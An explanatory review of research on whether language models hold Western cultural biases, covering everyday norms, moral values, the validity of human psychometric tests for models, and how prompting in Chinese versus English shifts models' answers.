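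To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about each of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The spread between societies in GPT-5.4's answers was 36% of the surveyed spread when the prompts were in English and 75% when the prompts about each society were in its own language. It averaged 36% again when the prompts about all four societies were in the same language, so the extra spread came entirely from using different languages for different societies.

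Some of that spread could have been correct. The researchers therefore calculated how much of the surveyed difference between societies each model recovered, where 1 is all of it. Switching from English to local languages raised the score from 0.21 to 0.36 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.48 to 0.53 for Gemini, while Claude hardly changed and GPT-5 got worse. Both gains are about as large as their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

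Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner comparison because respondents in both countries used the same Arabic questionnaire, so a change of language could not create a difference between them. On the same measure, the four models recovered between −0.02 and 0.10 of the surveyed difference in English, and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. None of them reproduced how the two countries' norms differ. The test was harder than most because the survey omitted kissing in Saudi Arabia, and the models' estimates are most accurate for that behaviour. Sampling noise in the survey would also lower these figures.

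### Moral values in 48 nations

A study of moral values found a clearer Western advantage. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 nations with the survey answers of 90,802 people. The survey used a scale from 1 to 5 to measure six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (fair rewards for merit), loyalty, authority and purity (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, estimated how the average person in each country would answer.

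The models overestimated the overall strength of moral concerns in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The team also surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

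Some of this gap could come from how people use rating scales. In some countries, respondents agree more readily with any statement, which raises their scores on all six concerns. Gelfand and colleagues corrected for such habits in their survey. Dolan mentions adjusting the moral data for age and sex, but not for these habits. A model that estimated people's values correctly but did not account for their habit of agreeing would seem to underestimate their morality.

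*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, the main paper, reports in its abstract that models especially underestimated purity, which concerns sanctity and degradation. This is compatible with the good results on vulgar behaviour, which researchers have linked to purity, because the two studies measured different errors. A model can correctly rank one country above another on concern for purity and still give both countries scores that are too low.

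The moral study used older models than the study of everyday norms. It also measured accuracy by comparing the level of the models' estimates with the survey, whereas the weak correlations for everyday norms measure how well the estimates matched the pattern across societies. In both studies, models were asked about other people, so neither measures the models' own judgments of what is right.

### When the prompt names no society

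Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society. They first compared this default profile with each model's own estimates for the 90 societies.

| Model | Nearest of its own estimates | Distance | Distance from the average of its 90 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Australia | 0.16 | 0.22 |
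| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.11 | 0.23 |

For Claude, the United States was second, at 0.17. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the nearest. In the models' estimates, the United States ranked only between 40th and 81st of 90 in closeness to the other societies, so it was not simply a typical country. When a prompt names no society, the model therefore gives roughly the answers it would give for Americans.

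When Eriksson and colleagues compared the models' default profiles with the survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model. A model's default can be close to its own estimate for the United States but further from Americans' actual answers because the models' estimates are inaccurate. GPT-5's default is only 0.11 points from its estimate for the United States, but its estimates for Western societies are off by 0.81 points on average.

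It is therefore misleading to say that models answer like Americans about everyday norms. Their default answers match their picture of Americans, but at least three other societies, and 23 for one model, have real norms closer to those answers than real American norms are. A rank of 4th out of 90 for the United States is still compatible with a lean towards WEIRD societies, but a rank of 24th is weak evidence for one. Comparisons with real World Values Survey answers avoid this problem, but they cover values rather than behaviour in places such as buses and libraries.

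Part of the mismatch may come from strictness. The study doesn't report how strict the default profiles are, but its other figures imply that at least three are stricter than the average society. GPT-5.4's estimates for the 90 societies average 0.64 points below the survey ratings, which means they are too strict. Its default profile differs from the average of those estimates by 0.30 points per scenario. Even if every difference were in the permissive direction, the default would still be 0.34 points stricter than the average society. By the same calculation, Gemini's default is at least 0.21 points stricter and GPT-5's at least 0.13. Claude's could be stricter or more permissive.

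Three of the four models are thus stricter by default than the survey's respondents, which would be unexpected if they copied the fairly loose United States. An overall shift like this would also bring a model closer to stricter societies in the ranking, even if its pattern of ratings were American. But the shift doesn't show that the models are tight. The respondents were mostly students, who may be more permissive than their compatriots, and the models may use the rating scale differently from people. Even among human populations, situational constraint and tightness share only about 30% of their variation.

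## Can tests designed for people measure a model's culture?

The models' apparent strictness about everyday norms may come partly from how they use a rating scale, and so may their scores for individualism or holistic thinking. Psychologists have spent decades checking what their questionnaires measure in people, but those checks don't cover language models. Models differ from human respondents in ways that can create a false cultural profile or hide a real one.

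### Ten runs are not ten people

GPT-4 averaged 5.01 on the Analysis-Holism Scale, compared with 4.87 for a sample of 702 people. Jin and colleagues report a p-value below .001 for this difference, but the difference is less than a third of the standard deviation among people (0.49).

Such a small difference can be significant because GPT-4's ten runs had a standard deviation of only 0.10. A t-value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which here is √(0.10²/10 + 0.49²/702) = 0.037, giving a t-value of about 3.8. If the ten runs had varied as much as people do, the standard error would have been 0.156 and the t-value only 0.9, far from significant. At temperature 0, the model adds nothing to the standard error.

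Treating repeated runs of one model as independent participants inflates the sample size, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out, even though runs in fresh sessions may be independent draws from that model's distribution of answers. The ten runs show that GPT-4 would probably score about 5.0 again with the same prompt, but not how it would score with a different prompt or how other models would score.

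For a claim about models in general, each model should count as one observation, however many times it takes the test. For a claim about one model, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample around independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of responses. In both cases, expressing the difference in standard deviations of human scores shows whether a statistically significant result is also large.

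Nguyen and Ahmad compared two kinds of noise with the differences between models. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across repeated runs to the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt. They then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. This noise-to-signal ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question.

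Adding the two standard deviations gives a higher estimate of the noise than the usual formula for independent sources. If both are 0.6 and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1, adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, while the usual formula gives √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85. The ratio would also be high if all models shared one profile, because the differences between them would then be small. A high ratio is therefore better evidence against calling one model Dutch and another Finnish than against a lean that all the models share.

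### Answering as an AI

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) asked GPT-4 how important leisure time is in its life, without specifying a perspective. The model sometimes chose 1 (very important) and sometimes 4 (not at all important), with the explanation that an AI doesn't need leisure time. Averaging the two would give 2.5, a moderate attitude to leisure that neither answer expresses. The other models showed similar patterns, and some, including two Claude models, seemed more likely to answer as an AI.

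Researchers could mistake this switching for a cultural trait. For example, a model that rates religion as unimportant because software has no religion would appear secular on the cultural map.

It also affects how often a model gives a valid answer. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn counted an answer as valid if they could match it to a number on the response scale.

| Perspective in the prompt | Language | Valid replies, GPT-4 | Valid replies, average of ten models |
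|---|---|---|---|
| None | Eleven languages | 55.2% | 89.7% |
| A human | Eleven languages | 75.1% | 92.7% |
| A person from a named country | Eleven languages | 81.7% | 95.0% |
| A person from a named country | English | 96.4% | 96.6% |

The perspective may not explain all of the improvement over the first row, because the other prompts also told the model not to repeat that it was an AI. Still, a study that drops invalid replies to a bare prompt could lose almost half of GPT-4's answers. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn therefore excluded the bare prompts from the rest of their analysis. This made their data cleaner but removed the prompts that come closest to a model's default profile.

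Researchers can instead tell the model which voice to answer in and compare the results. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) includes one instruction to answer as "a representative, average human being" and another to look for something in a language model's experience that corresponds to the question. Neither instruction is neutral. The first turns a self-description into a description of other people, as in the "Who am I?" test that Atari and colleagues used. But if a model looks individualist in both voices, its choice of voice can't explain the result.

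### Order, wording and refusals

Changes in question format that shouldn't matter can shift a model's answers as much as people's answers vary between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the models replied with a number or the text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data.

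*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that people's personality test scores hardly changed when researchers asked the questions differently (intraclass correlations of .88 to .94, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scores of four language models were generally less consistent.

The tone of the prompt also affects the results. When Nguyen and Ahmad made it friendlier or more combative, Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.4 units on the cultural map. On average, both tones moved the models towards self-expression and secular values, so a researcher's choice of tone could make a group of models look more Western. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings of the prompt, but the standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of these changes must have been small.

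Some findings depend on forcing the model to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues could not replicate the study's main findings when they allowed indifference as an answer. Without that option, a slight tendency to pick one outcome can look like a strong preference.

Refusals cause a different problem because they are concentrated among the questions on which countries differ most. Llama 3.1 refused to rate homosexuality or abortion in all 30 versions of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompt, and AceGPT refused to rate national pride. Filling the gaps with neutral answers doesn't solve the problem. When Nguyen and Ahmad did this for AceGPT as an illustration, the Arabic-focused model landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, partly because of the answer they had filled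 in.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also make the answers noisier. AceGPT sometimes refused to answer the original question about the importance of God, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45. Restoring the original wording lowered the ratio to 0.95.

The best support for the survey findings is still that so many models lean towards self-expression. A single model's exact position is much less reliable, particularly if it was measured with only one prompt and one order of answer options.

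### Agreement without a trait

Reverse-worded items make it possible to separate a trait from a general tendency to agree. On a personality test, "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, while "I keep my cool" indicates its opposite. Here are two invented respondents who answer both items on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
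| Respondent 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Respondent 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

The neuroticism score is the midpoint plus half the difference between the two answers. This gives 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 for the first respondent and 3 for the second. The bias is the average of the two answers minus the midpoint. A test with only the first item would give both respondents a 4.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied this method to 56 models and 20,993 people, using a 300-item personality test with nearly equal numbers of normal and reverse-worded items. People who agreed with the normal items tended to disagree with the reverse-worded ones (correlations of −.69 to −.82 for the five traits), whereas models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other (.61 to .81).

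They used this correlation, r, to calculate bias as a share of the differences between respondents, with the formula (1 + r)/2. For neuroticism, the share was (1 − .82)/2 = 9% in people and (1 + .68)/2 = 84% in models. Across the five traits, it was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, so general sycophancy doesn't explain the bias. The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models than in the 46 open ones, but still present.

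Cronbach's alpha can hide this bias, because it also rises if some models agree with everything and others with nothing. Among 29 personality and risk-taking measures, those with few or no reverse-worded items had alphas of .85 to .96 in models. Measures that balanced regular and reverse-worded items had negative alphas, and the average correlation between their items was close to zero.

These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's score comes from bias. If post-training had given every model the same personality, bias would account for nearly all the remaining differences. The study therefore doesn't rule out a shared profile. But the models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint of the scale once bias was removed, so this test shows little sign of a strong shared profile. Whether cultural measures would give the same result is unknown.

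One way to cancel a uniform tendency to agree with items on the Self-Construal Scale is to subtract the interdependence score from the independence score. With the averages that Jin and colleagues published, this gives +0.37 for GPT-4 and −0.08 for the human sample, so GPT-4 still leans slightly more towards independence. The drawback is that subtraction treats the two views of the self as opposites.

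Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier remedy for any questionnaire, which is to reverse the answer scale on half of the items without changing the statements. They have not tested it yet.

### Does the same score mean the same thing?

Even without response bias, a questionnaire might not measure in models what it measures in people. A test has structural validity if its answers correlate in the pattern the theory predicts. For example, answers to items about independence should correlate with one another. Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that each item has the same relationship to the underlying trait in each group.

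Suppose that people's answers to an item equal 2 plus their level of independence, while models' answers equal 3 plus theirs because post-training makes them more positive about everything. An answer of 5 then indicates a level of 3 in a person but only 2 in a model. Comparing two models would still work, because the extra point cancels out. If independence also affected models' answers more strongly or weakly than people's, a gap between two models' answers would not indicate the same difference in independence as an equal gap between two people's answers.

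*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must test for invariance before they interpret a model's scores in human terms. This requires many different models, because repeated runs of a single model show how its random variations correlate, which need not resemble how people differ from one another.

An experiment from August 2023 illustrates the difficulty. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak, 2025), GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 played adults from the United States or South Korea and completed a ten-item personality test 1,000 times per condition. When GPT-4 played Americans in English and Koreans in Korean, the simulated Koreans scored lower on all five traits, matching the direction of the difference between real Koreans and Americans.

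The structure was much less human. In the original American study, the two items on emotional stability had an alpha of .73. In GPT-4's answers, alpha was .19 with the English test and .16 with the Korean one. The scores were also too high and varied too little. As a result, the size of the simulated differences depends on how one measures them:

| Conscientiousness | Americans | Koreans | Difference in points | Difference in standard deviations |
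|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.80 | 9.42 | 1.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 12.57 | 11.57 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

GPT-4's gap between Americans and Koreans was smaller than the human gap in points but nearly twice as large in standard deviations, because its runs varied far less than people do. Most of its one-point gap came from switching between the English and Korean questionnaires. When GPT-4 used the same version for both nationalities, Americans scored only 0.14 points above Koreans in either language. A model can thus reproduce a known cultural difference even if its answers lack the structure that gives the scores their meaning.

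Human data often fail such checks too, including data from Hofstede's individualism questions and the tests of holistic thinking. When a model's answers to these measures are inconsistent with one another, the fault may be in the measure.

### From ticking boxes to behaviour

*Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early case of a mismatch between a model's questionnaire answers and its free responses. Mixtral's questionnaire answers scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion, but its open-ended responses to an everyday scenario scored 5.

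Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, compared four formats for the ten questions behind the cultural map. The first used the original options, the second reversed them, the third asked for a clear stance without offering options, and the fourth invited a free response. Five models answered as educated, middle-class men from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. For the two open formats, GPT-4o matched each reply to a survey option.

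When prompted in English to answer as a German, DeepSeek-R1 matched the German survey answer on seven of the ten questions with the original options but on only three with either open format. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern for the United States, improving from two matches to five. Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better with a culture when they can answer freely, but this depends on the scoring. With English prompts, the original format was best or joint best in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and country when only exact matches counted, but best in only two when near misses received partial credit.

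The published results for Bengali prompts are unreliable. For all five models, the Bengali scores in three of the four formats are identical to the English scores for the neighbouring format, which suggests a copying error.

About 5–7% of the open answers for Germany and the United States contained no codable position, mostly on questions about God and abortion. The multiple-choice formats could not show these evasions because they always produced an answer. Kabir and colleagues interpret the evasions as a reflection of German and American respect for private choices, but caution from post-training is at least as plausible an explanation.

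The mismatch between questionnaires and behaviour might also arise because human questionnaires ask about things that don't apply to models. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. The models' self-descriptions were highly consistent. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests, their ratings had an average correlation of only .09 with the self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. The people's ratings were informative, since they correlated at .51 with those of a panel of language models.

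Judging models fairly requires knowing how well questionnaires predict people's choices. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who completed a 21-item values questionnaire and later ranked the values that mattered in specific situations. About 53% of the time, a participant's questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher, compared with 50% for guessing.

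The true figure may be higher, because a language model matched the values participants chose to the questionnaire's ten categories, and any mismatches would push the result towards 50%. But participants' priorities also changed with the topic. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and social justice, but much less on personal life choices. A model that sounds individualist in a questionnaire and dutiful in its advice about work may therefore be no less consistent than a person.

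Similar advice can also come from different values. One Singaporean and one Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the Singaporean stressed accuracy, while the Chinese participant stressed public safety and social order. Studies of advice often rate only the final recommendation, which would miss this difference.

### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

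The human scores used as a benchmark are disputed as well. People deciding how strongly they agree with "I enjoy being unique and different from others in many respects" usually compare themselves with the people around them. Someone who is fairly independent by Japanese standards might rate their agreement 6, while an equally independent American, surrounded by more independent people, might choose 4. Steven Heine, who also co-wrote the WEIRD critique, described this reference-group effect with colleagues in 2002. The effect can make real differences between countries look smaller or even reversed, which is one reason psychologists disagree about self-report scales of individualism.

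Survey respondents compare themselves with the people around them, but a model has no such reference group. Its training text contains self-descriptions by people with many different reference groups, along with outsiders' descriptions of whole nations. If prompted to answer as a Japanese person, a model might describe Japan relative to the rest of the world, which Japanese respondents don't do. Its answer could then differ from the survey average and still be a better description of Japan. Without such a prompt, the model's default score may resemble a country's average only because that country's respondents were comparing themselves with one another.

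Concrete questions rely less on comparison with other people. Sorting a monkey, a panda and a banana requires no such comparison, and neither does listing answers to "Who am I?". Rating how appropriate it is to sing on a bus requires less comparison than rating how strict one's country's norms are.

### What a sound test would include

To test whether models are independent by default, as WEIRD populations are supposed to be, a researcher would need a questionnaire with equal numbers of normal and reverse-worded statements, and people in several countries would have to answer exactly the same version. The researcher would also need tasks that don't rely on self-description, such as dilemmas about family and work. People from those countries would give advice on the dilemmas, and raters would judge their advice and the models' without knowing its source.

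Each model would answer every item in a fresh session. The researcher would ask it to answer both as a person would and as itself, show the options in both orders, and use a set of rewordings chosen in advance. The model could decline to answer, and the researcher would publish the refusal rate for each question. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) also recommends recording every prompt, model version and setting, because developers can change a model without changing its name.

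The researcher would count each model as one respondent, with a margin of error that includes the variation between rewordings. Before collecting any data, they would specify which results would count against a WEIRD profile. The number of different models would still limit the precision. Contreras tested 25, and even the study's strongest link between self-description and behaviour, a correlation of .40 for verbosity, had a 95% confidence interval from −.18 to .70.

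## Does a model prompted in Chinese answer like a Chinese respondent?

Researchers who compare countries usually test Chinese people in Chinese and Americans in English, so a difference between the groups could come from culture or from the language of the test. Researchers can separate the two by giving bilingual people the same test in either language. They can test language models the same way, but studies published since 2025 have produced conflicting results.

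### How language affects bilingual people

Ji and colleagues randomly assigned their Chinese participants to a Chinese or an English version of the triad task, in which people pair words by category or by relationship. These are the average numbers of relational pairings minus categorical ones, out of ten triads:

| Students | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland Chinese in Beijing | 3.24 | 1.63 |
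| Mainland Chinese in the United States | 4.64 | −0.50 |
| Hong Kong Chinese in the United States | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Singapore Chinese in the United States | 1.38 | −0.38 |

Language made a significant difference for both mainland groups but not for the students from Hong Kong or Singapore. Language didn't explain the whole gap between Chinese and American students. Even when tested in English at the same American university, the Chinese students favoured categories significantly less than the European Americans did.

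The first experiment included only 25 mainland students in the United States, and it did not establish that language affects some Chinese groups more than others. A second experiment established this by testing 59 students in Hong Kong and 57 in Beijing in both languages, about two weeks apart, with a more balanced word list. The Beijing students again made more relational choices in Chinese, while the Hong Kong students answered similarly in both languages.

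Both groups read the same two written languages, so the structure of Chinese or English can't explain the difference between them. Ji and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how people learn the second language. Children in Hong Kong typically start English at about three and use the two languages side by side, so both languages may draw on a single set of associations. Mainland students learn English later, mostly in the classroom, and may have partly separate associations for each language. Scores on an English test did not predict how the students sorted the words.

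Language can also affect how people describe themselves. In an experiment reported in *Hablo Inglés y Español* (2017), Spanish-English bilinguals of Mexican descent rated themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English than in Spanish, matching the differences between Americans and Mexicans. But switching languages doesn't replace one cultural identity with another. In *Cultural Differences in the Hedonic Rewards of Recalling Kindness* (2021), Chinese-English bilinguals said they felt 13% Western on average when asked in English and 9% when asked in Chinese.

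If models were like these bilinguals, Chinese prompts would move their answers only part of the way towards those of Chinese respondents, or not at all. A model that gives the same answers in both languages is therefore behaving as some bilingual people do.

### GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5

The best-known evidence for a language effect in models comes from Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*. They gave seven measures to GPT-4 and to Baidu's ERNIE 3.5. Each model took every measure 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English, always in a fresh session. Four of the measures concern social orientation, which means whether someone puts the self or the group first, and three concern reasoning style. The results, as described by Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, all pointed the same way:

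| Measure | What the model did | Effect of prompting in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Three collectivism scales | Rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" | More interdependent answers |
| Overlapping circles | Chose two circles to represent a person's closeness to family, friends or colleagues | More overlap |
| Attribution | Rated whether personality or circumstances caused someone's behaviour | More weight on circumstances |
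| Syllogisms | Judged arguments that are valid but have implausible conclusions | More rejections |
| Expected change | Estimated, for example, how likely two fighting kindergarteners are to become lovers as adults | Higher probabilities |

The Chinese answers also more often included a range of scores or a statement that the answer depended on the situation. Psychologists associate both with holistic thinking.

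The circle task is useful evidence because it doesn't involve agreeing with a statement. A model that agreed more readily with everything in Chinese would score higher on a collectivism scale, but wouldn't therefore choose circles with more overlap. The syllogisms are harder to interpret. In one, the premises are that everything made of plants is healthy and that cigarettes are made of plants, and the conclusion is that cigarettes are healthy. Rejecting this argument counts as intuitive, holistic reasoning, but a model that was worse at logic in Chinese would reject it too. Testing arguments of the same form about meaningless categories would help distinguish these explanations.

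Two of the researchers told Dolan that the effects are "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards are meant for people, who vary much more than repeated runs of one model. The 100 runs also can't make up for a small number of questions. Most of the tasks had between 4 and 12 questions, according to the researchers' critics, Sun and Wang.

Lu and colleagues also asked the models for advertising advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that GPT favoured the slogan "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance" when prompted in English and leaned towards "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance" when prompted in Chinese. This difference needn't come from a different view of the self. A client who writes in Chinese probably wants to sell insurance to Chinese speakers, so a human consultant might also recommend the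 family slogan.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers kept the prompt in English but added "You are an average person born and living in China". The answers then closely resembled those to Chinese prompts. One possible explanation is that a Chinese prompt acts as an unstated cue that the respondent should be Chinese. Testing this would also require the opposite combination, a Chinese prompt with an American persona.

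In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in Chinese and English, pairing each language with a Chinese and an American cultural cue. They report that both language and cue influence the responses, but they tested only one message, from a friend showing signs of mild depression.

Comparing a model's Chinese and English answers shows which way the answers shift, but not whether they end up close to those of Chinese respondents. In Luther and Brown's study, prompting in Chinese made DeepSeek-V3.1 much less individualist, but its score was still far above China's published score. Prompting in Chinese made DeepSeek-V3 slightly more individualist.

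### Eight models and new questions

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that Lu and colleagues tested only two models, asked few questions and did not release their test items. Sun and Wang wrote new items and gave them to eight models, four American (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3). They required the models to give reasons for their answers and set the temperature to 0.

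| Experiment | Items | Average difference (Chinese minus English) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a situation will improve, from 0 to 1 | 60 | +0.005 | DeepSeek and Qwen higher in Chinese |
| Causes of behaviour, from 1 to 7 | 30, with four ratings each | +0.023 | Qwen higher, ERNIE and GPT lower |
| Syllogisms, yes or no | 30 | 0.000 | None |
| Future of a relationship, from 1 to 7 | 30 | −0.004 | GPT higher, Kimi lower |

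The average differences are close to zero, but language did change some models' answers. In the three experiments with ratings, 7 of the 24 differences for individual models were significant, whereas chance would produce about one. Four were positive and three negative, so the models did not shift in a common direction. Most were small. The largest was for Qwen, whose ratings on the causes of behaviour were 0.57 points (0.54 standard deviations) higher in Chinese.

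Using more questions makes it easier to tell whether an effect extends beyond a few items. In the first experiment, adding a sentence about how people grow and change raised the estimated chance of improvement by 0.165, about thirty times as much as switching to Chinese did.

However, the study has serious problems as a replication. Sun and Wang acknowledge that it is a conceptual replication, because they did not have the original items, but some of their experiments don't test the original claims. The first experiment is supposed to cover the three collectivism scales, but its sample item is about how likely the relationship between two people in conflict is to improve. That concerns expectations of change, not the importance of the group, so the original results on the collectivism scales remain untested.

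In the attribution experiment, the prompts in both languages told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person". According to Lu and colleagues, a Chinese persona makes a model's English answers resemble its Chinese ones. If they are right, this experiment should show little or no language effect, so the result can't count against them.

Sun and Wang's analysis of the attribution ratings could also have hidden an effect. For each of the 30 scenarios, the models rated four statements about personal or situational causes. The reported p-values are consistent with a test on all 120 ratings together, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the ratings for one type of cause. Without reversal, the averages would show how strongly the models agree with causes in general, not which causes they prefer. If a model rated personality 5 and circumstances 4 in English, but personality 4 and circumstances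 5 in Chinese, its average would be 4.5 in both languages even though its explanation had changed.

The paper's sample instructions also tell the model to make no assumptions about cultural background and to give a neutral rating of 4 if the scenario contains too little evidence. Both would tend to make answers in the two languages more alike.

The syllogism results are even harder to use. The methods section describes arguments that do or don't fit collectivist values, but the results compare "knowledge-based" with "reasoning-based" tasks. The reported accuracies of 40% and 34% are worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. For models this capable, such low scores suggest a problem with the scoring or the labels, so the null result is weak evidence that prompt language has no effect.

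An additional test, the closest to a direct replication, used four pictures of overlapping circles, one of them from the original study. ERNIE's choices changed with the language, as Lu and colleagues had found, while GPT's did not. At temperature 0, though, a test can miss a shift in a model's probabilities. If the probability of choosing a certain picture rose from 60% in English to 90% in Chinese, the model would choose that picture every time in both languages.

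Sun and Wang sent their critique to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. They say the journal declined it because it neither provided "further clarification around the original study" nor challenged the conclusions enough. That is fair for the attribution experiment, which could not have refuted the original finding. The results are more relevant to the broader claim about generative AI, because eight newer models showed no common response to Chinese prompts, even on the questions about relationships, which resemble one of the original tasks.

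### Effects that cancel out

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 in both languages on eight tasks. They ran each task 100 times with each model in each language, at temperature 1. To generate images, they used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 instead. The table shows results averaged across the American and Chinese models, with differences measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Size of difference | Same direction as in people? |
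|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaming an individual, from 1 to 7 | 4.68 | 4.74 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Blaming the group, from 1 to 7 | 3.05 | 2.93 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Extra objects in a generated landscape | 10.71 | 8.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Background objects in a scene description | 10.06 | 10.90 | 0.36 | No, reversed |
| Relational minus categorical pairings | 7.10 | 7.04 | 0.03 | No significant difference |

On the triads, language seems to have had no effect, and Hu and colleagues conclude that it failed to activate a different way of thinking. But they also report that ERNIE was more relational in English (6.78) than in Chinese (5.30). Because each average combines equal numbers of runs from the two models, GPT-4o's scores can be calculated from the others:

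| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| Average | 7.10 | 7.04 |

Both models changed by about one and a half points, GPT-4o in the same direction as mainland Chinese bilinguals and ERNIE in the opposite direction. The overall result was "no effect" because these two substantial effects cancel out when averaged. Their opposite shifts also contradict the idea that a Chinese model should be the one to become more holistic in Chinese.

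On attribution, the pattern reversed. ERNIE's answers put less blame on the individual in Chinese than in English, by about 0.7 standard deviations (calculated from the reported t-value of 4.96), while GPT-4o's showed no significant change. The task used a single scenario, and its two versions differ in more than language. In the English one, a coworker called "Z" at "a particular company" consistently shows up late. In the Chinese one, Xiao Li, a team member at a *danwei* (a workplace or work unit), is often late for meetings. A Chinese name is a country cue, so we can't attribute the difference to language alone.

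Even careful translation may not solve this problem. Ji and colleagues give the example of "pride", which has two Chinese translations, one usually negative and the other positive. Both translate back into "pride", so the standard check of translating a questionnaire back into the original language would not reveal the difference.

*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* (2026) reported that models rated humans as more emotionally perceptive than AI in English but not in Chinese. However, the study's translation check showed that the Chinese phrase for "emotionally perceptive" was closer in meaning to being considerate than to sensing emotions, so the difference may have come from the wording of the question.

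The scene descriptions went against the human pattern, perhaps because English prompts lead to wordier descriptions, as Hu and colleagues suggest.

The tasks about emotions show a similar tendency. Americans typically value excitement more than Chinese people do, and value calm less. When the models rated how often they would ideally feel each kind of emotion, their ratings for excitement were higher in English than in Chinese (4.52 versus 4.12), but so were their ratings for calm (4.93 versus 4.72). In English, ERNIE gave calm emotions the maximum score of 5 in all 100 runs.

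Hu and colleagues interpret this as a helpful assistant's enthusiasm hiding any cultural preference. The difference between the two ratings shows a slightly stronger preference for calm in Chinese (0.60) than in English (0.41), as the human findings would predict. But the English ratings for calm were already near the top of the scale, so even this small difference may be an artefact.

### "This" and "that"

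Researchers can look for language effects without asking about values by testing how respondents interpret "this" and "that". Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, gave 160 native English speakers, 160 native Chinese speakers and five models questions about two people at opposite ends of a long table, with a plate of fruit near each person and a third plate in the middle. One person says "Eat this plate" or "Eat that plate", and the respondent, taking the role of one of the two, has to work out which fruit is left.

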